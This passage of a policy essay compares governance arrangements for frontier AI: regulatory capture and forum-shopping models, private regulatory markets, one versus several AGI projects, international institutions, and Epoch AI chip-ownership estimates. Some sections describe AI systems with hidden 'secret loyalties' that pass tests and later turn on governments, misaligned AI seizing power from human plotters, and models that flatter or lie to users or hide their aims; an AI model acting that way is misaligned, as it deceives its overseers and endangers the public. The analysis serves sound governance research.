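Hiriart and colleagues accept that this result may be convincing where institutions are weak, but object that Shleifer and Vishny take the prize as given and don't consider how a government might respond to the bribery, for example by paying officials for honesty or having one official set a single fee. *Corruption* itself links very high corruption to weak governments that do not control their agencies. The two models are therefore less opposed than they look. Separation prevents capture in Hiriart and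 colleagues' model because a government sets the overseers' rewards, while it multiplies bribes in Shleifer and Vishny's because no government restrains the overseers.

If either of the two officials in the example can issue the permit alone, a firm that one official asks for 30 can offer the other 29. As long as the officials do not collude, this competition pushes the bribe towards zero. It protects an honest firm from extortion, but it also makes capture cheap for a developer with a dangerous model if the officials are willing to overlook the danger.

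### Choosing who will judge

A firm that can choose its overseer may be able to get a favorable judgment without bribing anyone. In a 2006 model of forum shopping by the economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole, the sponsor of a technology chooses the standards body that will judge it. A friendly body is more likely to approve the technology, but its approval does less to persuade users.

Two hypothetical standards bodies illustrate the trade-off. Both approve every safe model, but the strict one also approves 10 percent of unsafe models, and the lax one approves 60 percent. Users will adopt a model if they are at least 60 percent sure that it is safe. If they initially give a developer's model a 50 percent chance of being safe, approval by the lax body raises that to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.3), or 63 percent, which is enough, so the developer goes to the lax body. If users start at 30 percent, lax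 approval raises that to only 42 percent, while strict approval raises it to 81 percent, so the less trusted developer must go to the strict body.

Forum shopping is limited as long as users know how strict each body is, can refuse the product and would themselves be harmed if it were unsafe. Buyers of a technical standard often meet those conditions. The conditions fit AI less well where the harm would fall on strangers, such as the victims of a weapon that a model helped someone build, because a customer who bears none of the risk may accept a lax approval. If the law requires approval but accepts it from any recognised body, and customers never ask which one gave it, the developer has no reason to choose a strict one.

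### Regulatory markets for AI

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose letting AI companies choose their overseers under government supervision. Clark works at Anthropic, one of the frontier developers that such a scheme would regulate. Hadfield and Clark argue that governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and that industry standards bodies have the skill but do not answer to voters. Under their proposal, a government would set the results it wants, license several private regulators that can deliver them, and require AI companies to buy the services of one. The private regulators would write requirements, build monitoring tools and impose penalties. Companies could switch between regulators.

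This model lets companies choose their overseer, but only from regulators the government has licensed. The first version of the idea, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), already proposed that every licensed private regulator meet the government's targets and compete on cost and efficiency, not on how well it achieves public goals. If the government can measure the results, a lax regulator loses its licence and forum shopping does no harm. Otherwise, companies have every reason to move to the least demanding regulator.

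A government can count the accidents of self-driving cars and compare the regulators responsible for them. It can't do this for the danger that a model helps terrorists make a biological weapon, because there will hopefully be no incidents to count. Hadfield and Clark would have a panel of experts judge whether each private regulator's tests justify high confidence that the model is not vulnerable. The panel would judge methods instead of results. A company that captured the panel would no longer need to worry about the private regulators, so the risk of the panel's capture is common to all of them.

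Hadfield and Clark recognise that private regulators may help their clients to cheat. They would have governments audit the regulators and withdraw licences, and they expect competing regulators to expose one another's leniency. A government might also find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than 1,000 companies. Because the government would check later what a private regulator approved earlier, the two resemble the inspector and investigator in the model by Hiriart and colleagues. That model supports dividing oversight between a private regulator and a government auditor, but it offers no support for competition among the private regulators.

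Several governments can divide the power to license regulators. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition software. One country licenses all seven, a second licenses numbers 1 to 6, and a third licenses numbers 4 to 7. A company can sell in all three countries under a single regulator only if it chooses number 4, 5 or 6. A captor would therefore need all three governments to license a lax regulator before it could use that regulator everywhere. This protection lasts only while the governments judge independently. Hadfield and Clark suggest that poorer countries could save money by relying on the oversight of richer ones, but the poorer countries would then no longer be judging independently.

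The proposal also needs enough companies to regulate. Hadfield and Clark concede that a competitive market of regulators would be hard to sustain in a field with only two or three companies, because each regulator has to serve several companies and be at risk of losing them. A regulator with one large client would depend on that client, like the auditor described earlier. The number of frontier developers therefore limits the number of independent private regulators, and the scheme would work least well where control over AI is most concentrated.

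*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would let developers submit to one of several government-authorised private bodies or to none. Those that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers could avoid a strict body by choosing a more lenient one or by joining none.

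### How to pay a private regulator

*Both eyes open* studies regulatory markets with evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy their most successful peers rather than act with perfect rationality. The simulation contains 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies. A regulator can invest in good tests, which catch an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, or save the money and catch nobody. Companies race to bring a new system to market. Skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster, and a regulator that catches an unsafe company slows it down. Companies see how much their regulator has invested before they decide how to behave, so some learn to be safe only when their regulator has invested in good tests.

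The paper compares two ways for a government to pay regulators. A "bounty" rewards them for each unsafe company they catch. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back if the regulator has missed unsafe behaviour. In the main simulations, good tests cost a regulator 1 and the payment is 1.2. The results below are for a regulator whose companies are safe only under good tests.

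| Payment | Profit with good tests | Profit without tests |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −1.0 | 0 |
| Vigilant | 0.2 | 0 |

Under the bounty, a regulator with good tests deters its companies from unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch. It still pays for the tests, so it stops testing, and the companies become unsafe again. A bigger bounty would not solve this, since a regulator that catches nobody earns none of it. The vigilant payment rewards deterrence itself, but if companies become safe whatever the regulator does, a regulator without tests keeps the whole payment of 1.2, while one with good tests keeps 0.2 after paying for them. Testing then declines until unsafe companies return.

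The vigilant payment also depends on the government's own ability to find what the regulator missed. The model takes this ability for granted. If the government discovers only a share q of the missed cases, a regulator without tests keeps its payment the rest of the time, and good tests pay only if

payment − 1 > payment × (1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 1 ÷ payment. With a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover 83 percent of what its regulators missed. With a payment of 3, it would need to discover only 33 percent. But the simulations also show that generous payments keep regulators testing where society would gain more from speed than from caution, which the paper calls overregulation.

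Bova, Di Stefano and Han compare the market with a government that regulates companies directly and is just as good at catching unsafe ones. The government deters more unsafe behaviour but also overregulates more, because it never stops testing, whereas private regulators stop when testing is unprofitable. On balance, the researchers prefer the market. They also find that overregulation stops being an important concern once AI can do enough harm to outsiders, so the market's main advantage over a government regulator matters least when AI is most dangerous to the public.

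None of these simulations includes bribery, so they do not test the claim that many private regulators would resist capture. Bova and colleagues argue that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators. But a company that can choose its regulator needs to collude with only one. The simulation also leaves out that choice, since it matches companies with regulators. Bova and colleagues expect that, if the market set the price, companies would pay more to regulators that they believed would judge them favourably.

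In the model, a regulator might be easy to bribe. Under the vigilant payment, it earns only 0.2 more from honest work than from doing nothing, even when the government discovers every missed case, so a bribe of slightly more than 0.2 would be enough. The prize for winning the race, averaged over the race's length, is 100. The two figures may not be in the same units, because the simulation compares regulators only with regulators and companies only with companies. If they are even roughly comparable, a company could bribe its regulator with a tiny fraction of the prize. To prevent that, a government would have to threaten something much larger than the loss of one payment, such as the loss of the licence. Field data on firms that choose their overseer give some idea of how often such threats work.

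The table sets the formal models side by side.

| Model | Arrangement | Key assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiriart and colleagues | Separate inspector and accident investigator | Larger bribes cost more than proportionately to hide, and overseers do not collude with each other | Capture is cheaper to prevent |
| Laffont and Martimort | Information split among regulators | Regulators make only offers that every type of firm would accept | Capture is easier to prevent |
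| Shleifer and Vishny | Several officials, each able to refuse | Officials set bribes separately and no government restrains them | The total price of approval rises |
| Lerner and Tirole | Free choice of standards body | Users judge an approval by the body that gave it | Sponsors trade leniency against credibility |
| *Both eyes open* | Private regulators matched with companies | The government discovers what regulators miss, and nobody pays bribes | Vigilant payments deter unsafe behaviour and bounties do not |

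## The argument over one AI project or several

The number of developers raises the same question as the number of overseers. Some plans for governing AI would merge the leading western companies into one project, probably under the US government, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly any mental work a person can. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson updated in 2025, compares a single project with several competing ones in terms of racing, concentration of power and security against theft.

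A project here is an organisation that trains its own underlying model, so five companies that all need a regulator's permission before a large training run are still five projects. Some people who favour centralisation would call that arrangement centralised too, because one body decides who may train what. Part of the dispute is therefore about what "centralised" means.

### Racing

A merger would end the competition between western developers that tempts them to skip safety work, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain separate companies without a merger. Competition has some safety benefits too, because it gives companies an incentive to look for flaws in each other's systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and sell safer products if customers can tell the difference. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect a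 merger to reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much.

The effect on the race between the United States and China is harder to predict. A country that is far ahead can pause without losing its lead, so the size of the lead matters most. Suppose separate American companies would build AGI in 36 months and China in 48, a lead of 12 months. If pooling all the compute brought the American date forward to 30 months, the lead would grow to 18, and the United States could spend the extra six months on safety. But if China pooled its own compute in response and finished in 40 months, the lead would shrink to 10.

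Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a merged project might also be slower than the companies it replaced, because of bureaucracy, fewer competing ideas and Chinese countermeasures such as a blockade of Taiwan. They count slowness as a drawback because it reduces the lead, though people who think safety research mainly needs more time would count it as an advantage. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China could also find it politically difficult to pause, even with a long lead.

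*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single project for the whole world. It describes developers who want to slow down, or claim to, but fear that others would overtake them. It argues that a global project could choose a better balance between speed and safety. This assumes that everyone outside the project remains under restrictions, since otherwise the project would have rivals too. The paper also warns that the project might become powerful compared with any one of the states that set it up.

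### How one project would concentrate power

One of the three mechanisms Hadshar and Davidson describe is the loss of competitors. Rival developers gain from exposing each other's malpractice and employ the people best able to recognise it. They also compete to assure customers that their systems serve the customer and not the company. A single project would have more resources than any of the companies it replaced and would face neither pressure.

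A single project could also concentrate power by reducing everyone else's access to AI. Competing companies sell good models early and cheaply because otherwise a rival will. A single project would still want income, but it could sell weaker models at a high price and keep the best for itself. Hadshar and Davidson expect future systems to let people shape their lives in ways that today's chatbots do not, so they regard poor access as a serious loss of power.

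The project would also have closer ties to one government. Governments have limited capacity to work with developers (there is only one president, for example), so the United States would be more closely involved with a single project than with any one of five. The project would gain some of the state's other resources, and the project and the government would each lose the other as an independent check. Merging five equal developers would raise the HHI from 2,000 to 10,000, but the index does not measure these closer ties.

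A government could try to limit the project's power by letting many companies adapt and resell its models, making it publish its risk analyses, and forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Hadshar and Davidson object that these limits would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competitive pressure. A company with rivals loses customers if it sells poor products, but a single project that ignores a rule loses nothing unless somebody can enforce it, and enforcement gets harder as the project becomes stronger.

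*Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single project could end up under ruthless leaders, because competition to run an organisation intensifies as its power grows, and ruthless people are often good at winning such competitions. Konwinski (2026) argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that an institution controlling access to the most advanced AI can come to see itself as the technology's governor, however thoughtful its leaders are. Both dangers exist in separate companies too, but each company would have less power to misuse.

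A merger would matter less if the field were going to shrink to one developer anyway. Training costs are rising, and a few hyperscalers already own much of the compute. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this will leave only one project. They argue that there is room for two if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. If training cost each developer $100 billion and total revenue were $250 billion, two developers could take $125 billion each and both make a profit. But this assumes that total revenue stays the same when a rival enters. If competition cut it by more than a fifth, to below $200 billion, at least one of them would lose money. Price cuts large enough to do this are quite likely in an industry where, as Vipra and Korinek explained, training is expensive and serving another customer is cheap.

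One developer might also get far ahead if its AI took over AI research and quickly improved itself. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. It might also have to sell its rivals the parameters of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one.

### Seizing power with AI

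The most extreme result of concentrated power would be a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that people who seize a state have always needed others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and those people can refuse. If AI systems did their jobs, a head of state or the head of an AI project might no longer need anyone's consent.

A few senior people with exclusive access to AI abilities, for example in cyberattack or weapons design, could use them to build up their power until they could stage a coup. Another route to a coup is a secret loyalty, a hidden bias in an AI system towards the interests of its developer or a small group. Military robots with such a bias could pass every test and later turn on the government that bought them.

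Rival developers would make both routes harder. If several companies had comparable systems, the plotters would have no exclusive abilities, and their targets could defend themselves with a competitor's AI. Hadshar and Davidson also think that a single project could probably install a secret loyalty more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose it. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This helps only if the suppliers build on different models, because a loyalty hidden in a shared model would reach all of them.

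Rival developers protect the public as overseers do under joint approval, because a plotter has to evade or defeat all of them. The protection fails if one developer gets so far ahead that the others' systems are useless against its own. Close competition can also help a plotter, since a chief executive can use the race as an excuse to skip checks and balances. A human coup could also end with AI in charge, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with work they could not supervise, and a system with its own aims might be able to take power from them.

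### Security against theft

A thief who copies a model's parameters gets the model without paying to train it. With a single project, attackers have fewer security systems to break into, and the project has more money to defend them and better access to government help. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of stealing from a single project but, because it must divide its effort, a 33 percent chance against each of three separate ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67³, or 70 percent. To be as secure as the single project, the three would have to cut the attacker's chance against each to about 21 percent.

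The 50 percent might not stay fixed, however. Hadshar and Davidson expect a national project to provoke more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. A very large project could also have more weak points than the companies it replaced. One with 1,000 employees has more potential spies than three companies with 100 each. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't instead provide strong security to several companies or require it of them, though they say they are not experts on this.

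The effect would also depend on who was trying to steal the models. Better security would keep out many weaker groups, but China would have the skill to overcome more of it and a stronger motive to try. A single project is therefore more likely to stop models from spreading widely than to stop China from stealing them.

Hadshar and Davidson call the overall balance very unclear. Their best guess, also very uncertain, is that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They accept that they would be wrong if, for example, only a single project could be made secure, or if governments could not regulate a race between companies. They put the risk of doom from AI that escapes human control below 10 percent, lower than many others do, and have not modelled how it compares with the risk from concentrated power. They are more confident that whether either arrangement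 is done well or badly matters more than the choice between one project and several.

### More developers, more chances of a mistake

Having fewer developers may be safer even if they don't race. Every developer that trains a very powerful system risks making one that is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers did not intend. If one misaligned system is enough to cause a catastrophe, each extra developer adds to the danger. If each developer has an independent 3 percent chance of building one, six developers together create a 17 percent risk. Racing could raise each developer's risk, and at 6 percent each, the combined risk would be 31 percent.

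As with free choice of overseer, one failure is enough, so these figures are lower if the developers' failures share a cause. If all the developers use the same faulty training method, a sixth developer will add little to the danger. But the developers will also be less able to protect people from each other's mistakes, because a rival's system will have the same fault.

The argument also depends on attack being easier than defence. Otherwise, a safe system built a few months earlier might stop a dangerous one. People who hold this view point out that humans die easily, that threats to someone's family often work, and that an engineered pandemic seems easier to start than to stop. The pandemic example is convincing, but it is less clear that a misaligned system could defeat people who had equally capable AI on their side. If the only powerful system were misaligned, people would have no such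 help. A single project therefore reduces the number of chances for a mistake but makes any mistake it does make more dangerous.

### Whether one careful developer can protect the rest

Those who favor having several projects reply that one responsible developer might be enough to protect everyone. It could discover a reliable way to align AI and share it. It could show by experiment that ordinary training methods produce AI that seeks power, which might persuade other developers and governments to take precautions. Or it could show that a careful company can succeed commercially, which would take away the others' excuse for being less careful.

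Suppose each developer has a 40 percent chance of solving alignment. A single project would then leave the world without a solution 60 percent of the time. Five independent developers would all fail only 8 percent of the time, but at least one of them would fail 99 percent of the time. The 8 percent figure matters most if a solution spreads to the other developers, but the 99 percent figure matters most if it doesn't and one careless developer can cause a catastrophe.

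There are good reasons to doubt that one company's solution would spread to the others. A company that shared its solution might have to give valuable secrets to its competitors. Evidence of danger would help only if the others acted on it, and a government might have to make them. A company could try to attract customers by proving its AI was safe, but very few people could check the proof. The rest would have to trust a regulator or a testing institute, so the independence of overseers matters in this dispute too.

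Customers' behaviour in 2025 gave some support to both sides. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them, but many people switched to more capable models that sometimes lied to them. Customers can complain about flattery because they notice it, but they would probably not notice a model that hid its aims until it could act on them.

The best number of developers might also change as AI improves. Until AI can design weapons that threaten civilisation, a careless developer can do only limited damage, and the example set by a careful one may outweigh that damage. After that, a single careless developer may be enough to threaten civilisation.

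### Designs that combine the two

A government could let one project train models and many companies sell them. The project would only train the base model and test it for catastrophic dangers. More than five companies would then adapt the model to different uses and compete for customers. Western developers would no longer race to train larger models, and the project could not charge the public monopoly prices. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a version in which the project must share models close to the most advanced.

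The companies would have the expertise to expose malpractice by the project. But they would depend on it for the base model, their most important supply, and resource dependence theory suggests that they would hesitate to offend it. A secret loyalty planted in the base model could also reach every company's customers.

Hadshar and Davidson also describe the reverse arrangement, in which several projects would each need a central body's approval before training a much more capable system. The projects would remain rivals and could watch one another, but whoever captured the central body could block all of them.

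*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes keeping some variety inside a government-led project by giving each research approach its own team. Teams could merge if one direction looked especially promising. This would reduce the risk of relying on a single mistaken idea, but it would do little to prevent capture, because all the teams would have the same leaders. The paper also recommends that those leaders plan how they would use a decisive advantage without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. It acknowledges that this may be impossible, in which case the project should be willing to put diplomacy first.

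Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would follow if the first project gained enough of an advantage to become a world government in practice. For that case, it favours a project run by a coalition of democratic countries over one run by a company, whose AI might obey its chief executive. If one member of the coalition turned authoritarian, the others could oppose it. Votes would be weighted so that small countries did not have disproportionate power, and fixed so that no country could gain votes by rapidly increasing its population of people or digital minds. The arrangement would expire after a set period, because people could later design a better one with the help of AI.

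The note does not claim that these features are best overall. It acknowledges that a company is less likely than a government project to become a world government, because the company's own government can monitor it and take it over by force. Private development therefore has worse internal safeguards but a stronger external check. That check would be weakest for a coalition that included most of the powerful countries.

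### One international institution or many

Countries face a similar choice over the institutions that make international rules for AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares a single umbrella body with a patchwork of separate ones, using the history of trade, environmental and security agreements. A central body has more political power and is cheaper to take part in. The World Trade Organization is so influential that environmental negotiators avoid measures that might conflict with its rules. In a patchwork, one body's rules can undermine another's. For example, the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons for decades, although they are potent greenhouse gases.

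Large agreements take a long time to negotiate. Nineteen countries took eight months to agree to tariff cuts of 26 percent in 1947. In the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to cuts of 38 percent. A central body also has to choose between strict rules and wide membership, because the states that lead in AI may be the least willing to accept strict rules.

Cihon and colleagues argue that powerful parties could gain undue influence under either a central body or a fragmented system. Lobbying one body is cheaper than lobbying many, which makes a central body easier to capture. They cite undue corporate influence on the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic as evidence that no institution is fully immune. But a fragmented system may also suit powerful parties, because they can afford to send representatives to every meeting. Smaller parties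 can't, so many of the civil society groups that might object would be absent.

Cihon and colleagues also point out that a patchwork fails as badly as a central body only if all its institutions fail at once. This is reassuring if the institutions must approve decisions jointly, but not if a state or company can choose which one to use. When a United Nations trade body tried to address intellectual property, developed countries pushed the issue to another organisation and later to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries.

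Forum shopping can also do good. Campaigners against landmines changed forums and won a treaty banning the mines. But the United States has led most successful moves between forums, so the freedom to choose a forum seems to help the powerful most.

Cihon and colleagues think a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork of institutions, but a badly designed one could be worse because it would be hard to replace. For now, they suggest monitoring whether the existing bodies contradict each other, cooperate and fill gaps in the rules. Their examples cannot isolate the effect of the number of institutions. For instance, the WTO had American support, and they accept that American power may partly explain its strength.

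### Disagreements about facts and about harm

Many of the premises are empirical, including whether China would speed up in response to a merger, how well a government can secure several companies, how often developers find each other's faults, and whether their failures have common causes. Researchers can investigate some of these now, though nobody will know how China would react to a merger unless one happens. Other premises are judgements, such as how bad a permanent dictatorship would be compared with human extinction, and how valuable it is to let people with different beliefs try out different futures.

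In the table, each project has an independent 3 percent chance of making a catastrophic mistake. A small group has a 10 percent chance of seizing power if there is one project, and each additional project halves that chance. All these numbers are invented. The last three columns show the sum of the two risks after multiplying the chance of a power seizure by one half, one or two, depending on how bad a seizure would be compared with a catastrophic mistake.

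| Projects | Chance of a catastrophic mistake | Chance of a seizure of power | Total harm if a seizure is half as bad | Total harm if equally bad | Total harm if twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 10.0% | 8.0 | 13.0 | 23.0 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 5.0% | 8.4 | 10.9 | 15.9 |
| 3 | 8.7% | 2.5% | 10.0 | 11.2 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 11.5% | 1.3% | 12.1 | 12.7 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 16.7% | 0.3% | 16.9 | 17.0 | 17.3 |

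The best number of projects is one if a seizure of power is half as bad as a catastrophic mistake, two if they are equally bad, and three if it is twice as bad. People who agree on every fact can therefore disagree about a merger, and someone can consistently prefer two projects to either one or six. The facts matter just as much. If each project's chance of a catastrophic mistake were 6 percent instead of 3, one project would be best even for someone who considered the two outcomes equally bad.

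## Measurements of who owns and uses AI chips

Few AI developers disclose how many chips they have. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI. It estimates ownership and use of AI chips separately because OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. By these estimates, ownership is moderately concentrated and chip design is much more concentrated. Use by developers can look highly concentrated or hardly concentrated, depending on which users count as part of the market.

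### Ownership

The five hyperscalers owned 71 percent of the world's tracked compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone held about a quarter, equivalent to around 5 million Nvidia H100 chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). TPUs, chips that Google designs itself, account for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents.

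These figures bound the HHI for ownership. Meta owned about 2.3 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, or 11.5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That leaves about 34.5 percent for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together. If those three held equal amounts, the HHI would be about 1,150. Even if one of them had nearly as much as Google, the HHI could not be much above 1,600. Both values fall in the moderately concentrated range, which ends at 1,800.

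Companies rarely disclose their chip purchases, so Epoch AI estimates them from sales. It divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips sold, then allocates the chips to buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Financial analysts have estimated each customer's share of that half, and Epoch AI checks these estimates against each company's capital spending. For 2025 it attributes 21 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, about 13 percent to Meta, about 9 percent each to Amazon and Google, and 7 to 8 percent to Oracle.

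Revenue shares slightly understate the largest buyers' share of chips, because these buyers pay 5 to 10 percent less per chip. If the hyperscalers provide half the revenue and pay 90 percent of the full price, the average price is about 95 percent, so they get about 6 percent more chips per dollar than the average buyer. Epoch AI also credits Google with every TPU and Amazon with every Trainium chip, which is why the five companies own only around 60 percent of the compute from Nvidia chips but 71 percent of the total.

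The method has several gaps. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to buyers that Epoch AI cannot list in full, many of them probably small cloud companies. The totals exclude Nvidia's unsold stock, which was worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. Epoch AI counts chips as owned once the manufacturer books the sale, which may be months before anyone switches them on. When outside investors own part of a data centre, as they do with one of SpaceX's, Epoch AI assigns all the chips in it to the technology company.

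Revisions to these estimates can be large. In March 2026, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after using figures Amazon had disclosed. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips under both Oracle and "Other", which inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents. The double count probably explains why Epoch AI elsewhere gives the hyperscalers' share as about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent. If they owned 14.2 million H100-equivalents, they would have 71 percent of a total of 20 million, but 68 percent of an inflated total of 21 million.

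The choice of unit also affects the result. An H100-equivalent measures a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so it is a better guide to training than to serving customers, which depends more on memory. Epoch AI has since built a second index for serving AI agents. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided 50 percent of the world's peak speed but about 73 percent of its capacity on the new index, according to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). A company with many Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share of the capacity to run agents than its share of H100-equivalents suggests. The second index is also inexact. In a test with one large model, a Blackwell system achieved about half the speed the index predicted.

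### Use by frontier developers

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers had available for research, training and serving customers at the end of 2025. Two of them, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, are divisions of hyperscalers. A third, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), belongs to SpaceX. The table adds each developer's share of the five's combined compute, its share of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents then operating worldwide, and the points each share contributes to the HHI.

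| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five | HHI points | Share of the world | HHI points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4% | 809 | 10.9% | 119 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8% | 668 | 9.9% | 98 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4% | 377 | 7.4% | 55 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3% | 264 | 6.2% | 39 |
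| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0% | 101 | 3.8% | 15 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | | 100% | about 2,220 | about 38% | about 325 |

Some of these estimates are much firmer than others. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) bases the OpenAI figure on the company's disclosure that it was using 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power. Epoch AI converts that power into a number of chips using the mix Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million in the table.

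The Anthropic estimate depends mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI widened the interval because a rival is not an ideal source. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much on cloud compute as OpenAI did in 2025, although it had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power according to the memo. Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips.

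Epoch AI estimates Google DeepMind's chips by taking the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, assuming that 69 percent were running, and assigning 46 percent of those to DeepMind. Google has said that about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but it does not publish DeepMind's share, which could plausibly range from a third to two-thirds. The Meta estimate has the same problem, because Meta uses many of its chips to choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI is easier to measure because most of its chips were in two large data centres in Memphis, Colossus 1 and 2. The documentation gives SpaceXAI a slightly higher median, 635,000, but using that figure would change the HHI among the five by less than 10 points.

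The world total is also uncertain. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were operating if chips take one quarter to install, or about 12 million if they take two. With a total of 12 million and the same medians, the five would have 51 percent of the world's compute and contribute about 580 points. This probably overstates the effect of the longer delay, which would also reduce the estimates for Google DeepMind and Meta.

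### Which users belong in the market

The HHI among the five developers alone is about 2,220, well into the highly concentrated range, largely because only five are listed. Five equal shares would give an HHI of 2,000, the minimum for any five companies, and the developers' uneven sizes add only about 220 points.

The five contribute about 325 points to the world index when their shares are measured against all operating compute. This is a lower bound on the index, because the users of the other 62 percent would add to it. If none of those users used more compute than OpenAI, the index could not exceed about 1,000, the bottom of the moderately concentrated range. The five's contribution would rise to roughly 530 if Google and Meta were counted as whole companies, including the chips that run their own services but not those Google rents out.

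A merger between OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the index among the five by about 1,100 points, far more than the 100 that trigger the American presumption against mergers in a highly concentrated market. In the market for all compute, it would add about 160 points, but the presumption would not apply because the index there is far below 1,800.

The relevant market depends on how easily compute can move from one use to another. If Meta could, within weeks, move the chips that run its advertising to training a frontier model, those chips would limit the power of the leading developers and should count as part of the market. Meta did shift its priorities towards frontier AI in 2025. A small company's chips are less useful for frontier training, which takes many thousands of linked chips and scarce staff. To estimate how many organisations could build a frontier model next year, it therefore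 makes sense to use something close to the five-developer market, perhaps with Microsoft, Amazon and the leading Chinese developers added. The wider market is better for judging whether a hospital or university could find compute to run an existing model.

The merger thresholds also do not fit either calculation well. Competition authorities normally apply them to companies that sell competing products, while these figures measure how much of an input each developer has. A developer with a small share of compute may sell a very popular model. The estimates also count all chips available to a developer as used, even if some are idle.

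### How two developers could come to use most compute

OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18 percent of operating compute at the end of 2025, and their share is probably rising. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI illustrates what would happen if two developers started with 20 percent and kept up that difference in growth. After t years, their share would be

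share = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)ᵗ

which gives 41 percent after two and a half years and 84 percent after five. Epoch AI rounds these to a doubling and about 80 percent. If each of the two then had 40 percent, they alone would contribute 3,200 points to the world index, and even the wider market would be highly concentrated.

The formula passes 100 percent before the end of the sixth year, so the trend must end before then. Until it does, the two developers' compute can grow faster than the chip industry because they can take compute that others would have used. Once they use most of the compute, their share has little room to rise, and they can grow only as fast as the industry does. For their compute to keep quadrupling, spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year, even allowing for better chips. Epoch AI expected that spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026, almost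 1 percent of world output. Three more doublings would take it to about 8 percent of today's world output, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. If the two quadrupled their compute each year but the world's total grew 3.5 times a year instead of 3, their share after five years would be 39 percent instead of 84. Total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). If that continues, growth in total capacity will eventually slow to the same rate, and the two leaders could gain share while growing more slowly themselves.

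The five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 118 percent more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed growth of about 70 percent, so the supply of compute may grow faster than in its illustration. But all of the five except Microsoft now spend more on capital projects than their operations bring in and need outside money to continue, which could slow that growth.

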